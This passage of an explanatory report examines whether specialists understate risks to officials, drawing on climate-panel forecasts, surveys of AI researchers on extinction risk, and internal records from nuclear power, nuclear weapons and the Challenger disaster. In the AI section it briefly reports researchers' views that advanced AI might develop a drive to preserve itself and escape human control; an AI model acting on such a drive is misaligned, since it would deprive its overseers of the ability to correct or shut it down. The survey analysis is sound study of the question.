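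A post on RealClimate (2019) called the thesis unconvincing and attributed its examples, including sea level and the ozone warning, to a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. On this view, the 2007 report left out faster ice flow because scientists could not calculate it, not because it was frightening. If the missing process had slowed the rise in sea level, the same preference would have made the forecast too high. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare how experts treat poorly understood processes that would worsen climate change with how they treat ones that would lessen it.

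### Forecasts and measurements

Brysse and colleagues relied on several reviews that compared the panel's forecasts with measurements up to about 2009.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | The 1990 report predicted faster warming than later reports | Warming was slower than the 1990 forecast and in line with the next three taken together |
| Sea level | The 2001 report predicted a rise of less than 2 mm a year | Seas rose 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
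| Arctic summer sea ice | Models in the 2007 report predicted a gradual decline | Ice retreated much faster than in any of those models |

The panel therefore clearly underestimated sea level rise and Arctic ice loss in these years, but it did not consistently underestimate warming, its most prominent forecast and the basis for many others. Even for sea level, the 1990 report's central forecast was too high. If scientists generally played down danger, their temperature forecasts should have been too low as well, unless they felt less need for restraint where their models were better.

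Another reason the sea-level forecasts were low is that the upper ocean had absorbed about 50% more heat than scientists had previously calculated, and water expands as it warms. An author who used the older calculation would have sincerely given a figure that was too low. The reviews also shared much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The panel's apparent underestimate of emissions later looked less serious. Brysse and colleagues noted that emissions had followed the panel's highest scenarios until the financial crisis. But *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (Wynes, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the panel has since indicated that its worst-case scenarios are implausible.

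The panel has also exaggerated. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* recounts that, in its 2007 assessment, the panel wrongly warned that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within about 25 years. If the panel's scientists had always distrusted dramatic claims, they should have caught this mistake. Brysse and colleagues concentrated on the physical-science reports, so their conclusion may not apply to the panel's work on the effects of climate change.

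### Estimates from experts interviewed alone

If a committee's report hides its members' fears, they should give graver estimates when interviewed separately. In 1995 Granger Morgan and David Keith published structured interviews with 16 leading American climate scientists, who gave probabilities for a range of possible outcomes. One question concerned climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles, which the consensus put at 1.5 to 4.5°C. On most questions, though not this one, Morgan and Keith found more disagreement than consensus documents usually conveyed. The interviews therefore suggest that consensus can hide a spread of opinion rather than a shared fear.

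Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010), in *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, interviewed 14 leading climate scientists, whose estimates differed more clearly from the official text. The panel's 2007 report had called a climate sensitivity of 2 to 4.5°C "likely", which the panel defines as a probability of at least 66%. If the remaining probability is split equally between higher and lower values, the chance of more than 4.5°C is at most 17%. Ten of the 14 put that chance above 17%.

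The scientists' more pessimistic estimates were not necessarily better. In 2021, with more evidence, the panel narrowed its likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, which makes a large probability of more than 4.5°C look too high. Fourteen people are also a small sample, and the method assumes that probabilities can express what each of them knows. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty* (Millner, Calel and colleagues, 2013) examined that assumption. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) recommended using such interviews to supplement other evidence.

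### What the panel's authors expect

Surveys reach many more experts but use simpler questions. In late 2022 Wynes and colleagues invited 909 of the panel's authors to predict the course of climate change, and 211 replied. Their median forecast was a peak of 2.7°C of warming by 2100. Of the respondents, 86% expected more than 2°C, the upper limit in the Paris Agreement, and 58% saw at least an even chance of reaching 3°C.

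The Guardian polled the panel's lead authors and review editors in 2024, and 380 of 843 replied. Only 6% thought the world could still limit warming to 1.5°C, according to Table.Media's *Survey* (2024), and Wynes and colleagues report that 77% expected at least 2.5°C. In a 2021 Nature survey, 60% of the panel's physical science authors thought 3°C or more was likely.

These answers sound much gloomier than the panel's reports, which describe what would happen under different levels of emissions without giving the probability of each level. Critics say this leaves officials to choose a scenario for themselves, while defenders say probabilities would make the future seem more certain than it is. The median forecast, 2.7°C of warming, matched an independent public estimate of what would happen if governments kept their existing policies. That estimate fell to 2.1°C if governments also met their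 pledges and targets, so the answers suggest doubt about governments' promises more than hidden alarm about the climate's response.

A physicist has no special expertise in whether China or the United States will meet a 2050 target, so the forecasts deserve less weight on that question than on how much warming a given amount of emissions would cause. The median author expected the world to reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2075, a date that fits about 2°C of warming rather than the median forecast of 2.7°C. The mismatch might reflect graver views about the climate itself, if some authors believe that models underestimate warming. Others may not have known how the two forecasts relate, or may have answered more hopefully when asked about success. Wynes and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

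They also asked authors what the average colleague would answer, which let them test for pluralistic ignorance. They found none on warming. The median answers were 2.7°C of warming and a 50% chance of reaching 3°C, both for authors' own views and for their guesses about colleagues. Authors slightly overestimated their colleagues' optimism about cutting emissions, guessing that the average colleague expected net zero in 2070 rather than 2075.

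The larger error was that authors who expected unusually high or low warming tended to think their colleagues expected the same. The correlation between an author's own forecast of peak warming and the one they attributed to colleagues was 0.62. Hansen's impression that much of his field privately agreed with him could have come partly from the same tendency. When an expert tells officials that most colleagues share a view, the officials should ask for a survey.

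Worried scientists may have been more willing to answer the surveys. If everyone who didn't answer the Guardian's poll expected less than 2.5°C, the true share expecting at least that much would be 35%, not 77%. The same extreme assumption would reduce the 86% in the other survey to 20%. Wynes and colleagues adjusted their results for gender, continent and working group, which barely changed the averages, but they could not adjust for how worried the non-respondents were.

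## Surveys of AI researchers: what they believe and whether they hold back

AI researchers disagree about whether their technology could end humanity, whereas climate scientists broadly agree that the planet will keep warming. In one large survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5%. In another, only about 3% of researchers named such a disaster as their main worry. So when an AI specialist gives a mild warning, an official can't easily tell whether the specialist is holding back or is one of the less worried people in the field.

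### A 5% chance of extinction or something similar

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey the group ran in October 2023. AI Impacts invited everyone it could reach who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. The invitation offered $50, promised to anonymise the results and did not mention risk. Of the people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

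All respondents were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each respondent also received one question chosen at random from three that were more direct.

| What researchers had to estimate | Median answer | Share who answered 10% or more |
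|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if machines surpass people at every task | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| AI advances causing this within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causing this | 10% | 51% |

Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in general, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, and their answers differed less than the medians did. The share giving 10% or more was 47% for the general question and 51% for the question about losing control. Because most people give round numbers, that small difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. Grace and colleagues accept that such sensitivity to wording is a reason to doubt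 the accuracy of the forecasts.

Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A journalist could accurately report either that most AI researchers are hopeful or that most see a real chance of catastrophe.

### The dispute over the wording

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that machines would surpass people at everything, which not every researcher expects. Dietterich thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion, and he doubted most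 respondents were analysing the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a researcher who took part and later regretted it, objected that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

The assumption about machines can't explain the main result, because the three direct questions did not include it and more people answered 10% or higher to those than to the question that did. Dietterich's doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers think the danger is real. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that people have often said nobody who works in AI is worried, and that even rough guesses can disprove this. But it calls the numbers rough estimates and recommends further analysis over acting on the exact figures, which concedes part of Dietterich's point.

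The format of the answers may matter too. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, members of the public gave estimates of AI risk that were nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that researchers who type 5% mean a probability that small, since they could easily have typed 0% or 1%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. Giving the lightning example to half of a sample of AI researchers would test this better than either argument does.

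Three of the questions also combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts admits that extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. An adviser who tells a minister that researchers see a 5% chance of AI killing everyone therefore overstates the finding.

If many sceptics refused as Dietterich did, the remaining answers would be gloomier than the views of the field as a whole. AI Impacts checked for this bias in several ways. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few people quit on reaching the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Among people who had thought about the subject little or not at all, the median estimate of the risk was still 5%. Researchers who had taken their first degrees in Asia were less likely to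 reply but gave higher estimates, so fuller participation by that group would have raised the figures.

These checks make it unlikely that committed campaigners produced the 5% median, but they can't show what the 85% of invited researchers who never replied believe. Of those who did reply, 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. If none of the others would have done so, the share among all invited researchers would be about 6%.

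### What researchers raise without a prompt

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers to name their own concerns for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, without offering payment. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited.

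The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, 10.6% mentioned malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% the effect on jobs. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an account of the survey, the British research programme Responsible AI UK answers "Our survey suggests not". The survey question can't support that conclusion, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction can reasonably be more worried about misinformation, which is already doing harm. The classification also matters, because O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, although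 some people in those groups may fear the same disaster. Together the three categories cover at most 8.4% of answers.

The two large surveys mostly agree where their questions overlap. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about 11 worrying scenarios. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Disinformation was also among the three harms that the London respondents chose most often from a list. Of those respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, which fits the optimism that Grace and colleagues found.

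O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters and leaving them little room to describe the risks in their own terms. Their open question has the practical advantage of resembling one a minister might ask. If she asked 100 of these researchers what worried them most, about three would mention extinction. If she asked for the probability of extinction or something similar, and they answered like the researchers in the 2023 survey, about half would say 5% or more. Officials can therefore miss a serious concern because of the question they ask, even if every specialist answers candidly.

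### How the choice of specialists changes the answer

Estimates also depend on which specialists answer. In the 2022 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues summarise, several groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments | 0.38% |
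| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% |
| AI experts | 3% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% |

Leaders in AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting of these leaders asked participants to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the range was 5% to 95%. The organisers did not give a response rate. Part of the difference comes from the definition. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

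Selection probably explains part of the high estimate, since these people chose to work on the danger. But they may also have studied it more closely than other researchers. A survey can't separate these explanations, because worry leads people to study the subject, which may then increase their worry.

People outside the profession who are interested in the subject can give high estimates too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked an audience at Harvard University a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, their average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, and the question was worded slightly differently. AI had also advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys, so some of the gap may reflect new evidence. AI researchers' views may have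 changed since 2023 as well.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer Delphi study in which 272 experts from around the world prioritized AI risks. In a Delphi study, participants answer in several rounds and usually see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. This lets experts learn from one another without meeting, but it can also draw them towards the majority. A ranking helps an official decide what to work on first, but it doesn't show whether the top danger has a 1% or a 30% chance of happening.

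### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind these differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a leading AI conference, along with doctoral students, some of his own contacts and members of an AI safety fellowship. He received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%.

Field's respondents fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a system that misbehaved, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. When respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6.

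Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those who knew less about it were more likely to think the risks overstated. But the correlation was only 0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in opinion. People who find the danger implausible may also have seen no reason to read about it. Field also had respondents read a short text, which in some cases argued for taking the danger seriously, but their views hardly changed.

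Respondents were less divided than the two clusters suggest. Although 43% thought people overstate catastrophic risks, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. An official who heard one of these researchers dismiss exaggerated warnings could easily come to the wrong conclusion that the researcher saw nothing to worry about.

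### Whether names would change the answers

Most of these respondents had little reason to fear for their reputations. Grace and colleagues promised to anonymise their results, and Field collected no personal information. None of these teams tested whether publicity changes what researchers say, which would have required promising anonymity to a random half of the sample and telling the rest that their names would appear beside their answers.

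Researchers sometimes warn of extinction under their own names. In May 2023 many prominent scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But the statement gave no probability, and signing it alongside colleagues is easier than publishing a personal estimate. Some people may have signed only because others had, as in Kuran's threshold model.

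Attaching names to survey answers could raise some estimates and lower others. A researcher at a company raising money may find a high estimate awkward, while one at a safety organisation may hesitate to publish a low one. If both moved towards what their colleagues expect, named answers would differ less within each workplace and more between workplaces. Officials would then see two confident camps, even though an anonymous survey would show a wide range of opinion in each.

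Survey designers can estimate how many respondents have understated a risk to officials without asking anyone to admit it directly. They could show half of a sample four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of the respondent. The other half would see the same statements plus a fifth, "I have told an official that a risk was lower than I believed." If the first group's average was 1.6 and the second's was 1.9, about 30% of the second group had probably done so, but nobody could tell which individuals. The method needs a large sample because small chance differences between the groups can obscure the result.

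### Silence at work

In October 2026 Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, published a poll of AI workers. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing shares in their company.

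It is unknown how many people the agency polled or how it found them, which could matter a great deal. If only half of all AI workers had kept quiet in this way, but they were between four and five times as likely as the others to take part, the poll would still have found 82%. The respondents also seem to have been unusually worried, since 72% said they would support a pause, whereas only 35% of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey preferred slower progress. This is weak evidence, because the questions were different and opinion may have changed in three years.

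The headline figure also covers more than safety, because the question was about concerns over "safety, capability, or accuracy". It would include an engineer who said nothing when a colleague exaggerated what a product could do. Nearly a quarter of respondents thought their company overstated its AI's abilities. Silence about such exaggeration could make officials think a system is more powerful, and perhaps more dangerous, than it is.

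Staying silent about safety in a company meeting is different from misleading an official, but it can have the same effect if the person who briefs the government relies on what colleagues said in the meeting. Sometimes officials learn of workers' worries by another route. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government that found significant concern about safety among workers at leading AI companies. Officials can learn from such a report that the worries exist, but not what share of the workforce has them or how many workers keep them from their managers.

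A better source may come from AIWI, an organisation that studies how AI workers raise and disclose concerns. It designed an anonymous survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and plans to publish a report. The report will not compare companies, which removes one reason for employees to make their own look better or worse than it is. But AIWI has to check that respondents work at these companies, and more thorough checks may make anxious employees more afraid of being identified.

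### No single specialist view

An official can't test an adviser's candour by comparing her estimate with a figure for the whole field. In the 2023 survey, 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, so an adviser who tells a minister that the risk is 1% may be saying what she thinks. The comparison also depends on which average the official uses, since answers to one question about extinction or disempowerment had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. To detect self-censorship, researchers would need the adviser's confidential estimate as well as the advice she gave.

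Researchers agree more about what to do. In the 2023 survey, 70% said that society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. An adviser who told a government that specialists saw no need for more safety research would misrepresent most respondents.

Surveys can also show when a committee is unusual. If a government drew 12 members at random from the 2023 respondents, the chance that all 12 would put the probability of extremely bad outcomes below 5% is 0.42^12, or about 1 in 33,000. Nobody chooses committees at random, and members may persuade one another with good arguments. But a unanimous low estimate would be a reason to ask how the government chose the members and what each thought before the first meeting.

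## Internal documents from nuclear power, nuclear weapons and the space shuttle

Surveys of AI researchers record what specialists said when promised anonymity, but not what they told officials. Released internal documents sometimes contain both a specialist's estimate and the milder letter that legislators received.

### A reactor accident study that Congress never saw

In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident at a nuclear power plant could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor per year. Opponents of nuclear power often quoted the damage estimates. In 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the AEC to update the study, as Wellock (2021)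 recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The committee was preparing to extend the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would help pay compensation after a nuclear accident.

For the update, Brookhaven assumed that the core of a larger reactor melted, every safety system failed and the containment building had a large hole in it. In December 1964 its scientists expected the worst case to be 40 to 100 times as bad as in the first study, according to *Dilemma over Disasters*, a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over reactor regulation. Their final estimates were less extreme, at $17 billion of damage and perhaps 45,000 deaths.

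Clifford Beck, the AEC official who led the search for a way to present these results, hoped that a very low probability would balance them. He hired Planning Research Corporation to estimate it from about 1,500 years of reactor operation. The company was 95% certain that the risk of a catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 per reactor per year. If the risk were 1 in 500, the chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be 0.998^1500, or about 5%, so the record could not rule out a lower risk. A second estimate, which relied partly on expert judgement, ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff considered both estimates useless.

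The commissioners who ran the AEC heard about these problems only in March 1965, two months after Beck had discussed drafts with a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group. The committee's chairman urged Beck not to publish the results. The commissioners feared that the worst-case figures would slow the growth of nuclear power. One of them, John Palfrey, objected to withholding the study. He pointed out that the AEC was considering allowing reactors near cities because accidents were so unlikely, while asking Congress to renew a law that existed because companies would not accept the risk themselves.

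In June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that a major accident had become less likely but that the damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 study had estimated. Chet Holifield, who led the committee, had approved a draft. The letter was accurate, but a legislator reading it could not tell whether the damage might be twice or a hundred times the earlier figure. The wording suited the AEC because it made the danger sound serious enough to justify the law without giving opponents a number to quote.

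One AEC commissioner then persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to report on the study. When David Pesonen, who had campaigned against a nuclear plant in California, pressed Palfrey for a copy, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". The AEC released the papers only in 1973, after a lawyer for opponents of nuclear power threatened to sue.

The harm to engineering knowledge was small. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, the update mainly confirmed that if all safety systems failed, an accident would be worse in a large reactor than in a small one. The AEC's reassuring claims about probability may have misled officials more, though they seem to have been sincere. In May 1973 Norman Rasmussen, a professor whom the AEC had hired to lead a new study, gave the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million for a core-melt accident with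 serious effects on health. His team had done little of the detailed analysis by then. When it published a draft in August 1974, its overall estimate for an accident was 1 in 17,000. Wellock says this surprised even Rasmussen, whose team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. A confidential survey of AEC experts before 1974 would therefore probably have produced too low an estimate.

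### Hanauer's memo and Hendrie's reply

Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities". The company had claimed that the odds of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance were less than 1 in 400 trillion. Other experts put them between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

In September 1972 he sent colleagues a memo about containment buildings, which are meant to hold in radioactive steam after an accident. A conventional "dry" containment is large and strong enough to withstand the full pressure of the steam. In a pressure-suppression containment, the steam passes through a pool of water or over ice and condenses, so the building can be smaller and weaker. If some of the steam bypasses the water or ice, the pressure may rise above what the building can take.

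Hanauer (1972), in *Pressure-Suppression Containments*, gave several reasons to think this could happen. At the Quad Cities 2 plant, five valves that should have been closed had stuck partly open, and the indicators meant to show this had failed to do so. Nobody tested the wall between the two parts of the containment for strength or leaks. The AEC had also accepted General Electric's interpretation of some ten-year-old test results for years before deciding it was wrong. Hydrogen was a further danger because the same amount would be more concentrated in a smaller building.

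Hanauer gave no probability of failure. He acknowledged that the design had some safety advantages but thought the disadvantages were greater. He recommended that the AEC discourage the design and stop accepting it in new applications after a date perhaps two years away. He did not propose closing any existing plant.

Joseph Hendrie, another senior regulator, replied five days later in a note to John O'Leary, who was in charge of licensing. Hendrie (1972) called the idea "attractive" in some ways and agreed that dry containments had the advantage of simplicity. But he wrote that reversing such a well-established policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". He said it would cast doubt on plants already licensed, could make it impossible to license others under review, and would create more turmoil than he could bear to think about.

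In his note, Hendrie objected to the consequences of acting on Hanauer's technical points but didn't dispute any of them. A regulator may reasonably weigh those consequences, and O'Leary, the official responsible, received both the warning and the argument against it. But people inside the AEC knew more than Congress and the public heard. By 1978 senators had learned of the two memos and wanted a hearing, but they did not question the two men until February 1980.

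By then Hendrie was a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In a letter to Senator Gary Hart, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980), he defended other notes he had written at the AEC between 1972 and 1974. He explained that they left out background his colleagues already knew and that some contained wry humour or bad temper, so outsiders reading them years later could easily misunderstand them. The remark about turmoil may have been partly a joke. But such informal notes are useful because Hendrie is unlikely to have stated his worry about the industry's survival so plainly in a public document. Nuclear regulators later set up formal procedures for staff who disagree with a decision.

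### Sixteen years of warnings about nuclear bombs

Sandia National Laboratories designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, including the electrical systems that prevent an accidental detonation. Bob Peurifoy took over weapon development there in September 1973. By the end of the year he had concluded that older bombs carried by aircraft might behave unpredictably in a fire or crash. He thought nobody could go on assuming they were safe, though he did not claim that they were unsafe. He wanted to fit them with a better safety system that Sandia had recently invented.

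He first met opposition within Sandia. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, describes a February 1974 briefing for the laboratory's top managers at which the opponents of changing the bombs prevailed. They argued that changes would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. Stevens, a safety engineer at Sandia for most of his career, took part in many of these disputes and admitted that his account of later events was opinionated and perhaps incomplete.

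Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, agreed with him. In April they briefed Major General Ernest Graves, who oversaw weapons work at the AEC, but Graves and his staff showed little reaction. On 15 November 1974 Fowler sent Graves a formal letter recommending that the government retire or modify seven types of weapon and replace four others over the next ten years. Until then, he wrote, the government should tell the Secretary of Defense about the risk and keep these weapons on aircraft ready for immediate take-off only where national security absolutely required it.

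Graves and Donald Cotter, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear weapons, later visited Sandia to see weapon parts damaged in fires and crashes. Stevens said they reportedly became so angry that their comments made no sense. In his view, the government responded to the letter mostly by delaying while it carried out detailed studies of each weapon, although he thought the studies were excellent.

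By mid-1985 Sandia had given its briefing about 245 times, to audiences that included some 800 people from outside the laboratory, among them several civilian heads of the military departments. In March 1988 Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the warning with the under secretary of energy, whose department had taken over the AEC's weapons work. The under secretary said that the secretaries of energy and defense should both have been told. Evidently the warning had not reached either of them, though they were the two people who could act on it.

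Welber sent another letter in early 1989, shortly before he stepped down as president. The draft he received was addressed to the under secretary. He softened the wording and sent it to a lower-ranking official instead, to stay on good terms with the office that Sandia dealt with directly and depended on for its work. He got no answer.

Officials also asked for numbers that the engineers thought nobody could supply. Since 1968 the standard had been that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident must not exceed one in a million. The Department of Energy had long maintained that parts damaged by fire behaved too unpredictably to calculate such a probability. In 1989 Robert Barker, who then held Cotter's former post at the Pentagon, nevertheless insisted that a study of the SRAM-A estimate specific probabilities. The SRAM-A, a short-range missile on bombers kept ready for war, was the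 most worrying weapon that remained. Unlike in the reactor case, where officials withheld numbers they had, the lack of a number here made a warning easier to put off. The calculations supported the engineers, and the study, issued in July 1990, found that the missile's safety was inadequate.

In April 1989 Senator John Glenn, who was visiting New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, heard Peurifoy's briefing by chance and offered to raise the matter with the energy secretary. In May 1990 the Washington Post reported the dispute. Two weeks later Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the missiles taken off the bombers temporarily, and in December he made the order permanent.

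That month a panel of three physicists led by Sidney Drell published its findings in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). The panel was concerned that serious problems known "for at least a decade" had gone unattended for so long. It also quoted an earlier presidential task group, which found it distressing that engineers had identified ways to make the weapons safer in 1973 but the government only began modifying weapons in 1984. The panel attributed the slow progress to the Cold War, when the government put new weapons and military performance first and believed that existing designs and procedures were safe enough.

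The accident Fowler feared never happened. No American weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident, and the panel found that none had scattered plutonium since 1968. But there had been close calls. According to the National Security Archive (2022), when a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, one of its two bombs went through almost the whole arming sequence as it fell, and a switch left in the "safe" position prevented an explosion. An official who had not seen that report would be unable to tell a long run of good luck from safe weapons.

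### One in 100 or one in 100,000

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber rings were supposed to seal. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lowest from managers, whose figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

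The division between engineers and managers was less clear for the shuttle's main engines.

| Who estimated the risk | Chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers gave estimates much closer to the managers' than to the independent engineer's, so engineers did not always estimate a high risk. Feynman made his own rough calculation. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total, equivalent to 500 flights by a single engine, and had failed seriously about 16 times. Engineers had probably fixed many of the faults, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. That gave a risk of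 about 1 in 500 per engine per flight, not counting known faults that engineers had not fixed.

The managers had no comparable calculation. In a February 1985 document, NASA argued that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He offered two explanations for the managers' figure without choosing between them. They may have wanted to assure the government of success so that it would keep paying, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

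The shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011. Two shuttles were lost, the second when Columbia broke up during its return to Earth in 2003, which makes one loss in about 68 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 for the whole vehicle, it would have been about one in a million. The record clearly refutes the managers' figure, but it doesn't establish that 1 in 100 was exactly right, since two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any risk per flight from about 0.2% to 5%. The record is also weak evidence about the engine estimates, because the main engines caused neither loss.

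Another weakness of the engineers' figures is that Feynman collected most of them in interviews after the accident, when high estimates of the risk were easier to give and perhaps easier to believe. The record of earlier rockets is better evidence that the danger could have been known beforehand. A safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, about 1 in 24. Even after allowing for early design faults and special care, Feynman doubted that the technology of the time could achieve a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

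The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that NASA's managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives or hidden what they knew. When engineers first found that hot gas had damaged a seal, they treated it as a departure from the design, studied it and judged the risk acceptable. Similar and slightly worse damage on later flights then seemed normal, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. At each step people followed the rules and explained their reasoning to their superiors, and many of the engineers accepted the risk too.

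Much of Feynman's evidence fits her account. He described officials who treated earlier successful flights as proof of safety and who "fooled themselves" into thinking they understood the damage. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut three times as deep, officials claimed a "safety factor of three". But the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant the design was not working as intended.

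Vaughan's account is compatible with information having been withheld from the people in charge. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that it was too cold to fly. Their managers overruled them, and the presidential commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the objection. Her account mainly explains why the objection failed to persuade the people who heard it. They had approved many flights with damaged seals, and the engineers had little data on how cold affected the seals.

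The remedy depends on which of the two accounts is right. If managers privately believed the risk was 1 in 100 but told the government it was 1 in 100,000, officials needed their confidential estimates. If managers believed the figure they gave, they would have given the same answer in confidence, and officials needed to hear from the engineers or study the record of earlier rockets.

### Physicists and the end of the world

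In 1999 newspapers reported that a new particle collider at Brookhaven might destroy the Earth. The main fear was that it could create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert everything they touched into the same kind of matter. Brookhaven responded that there was "no chance" of a disaster, according to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears*.

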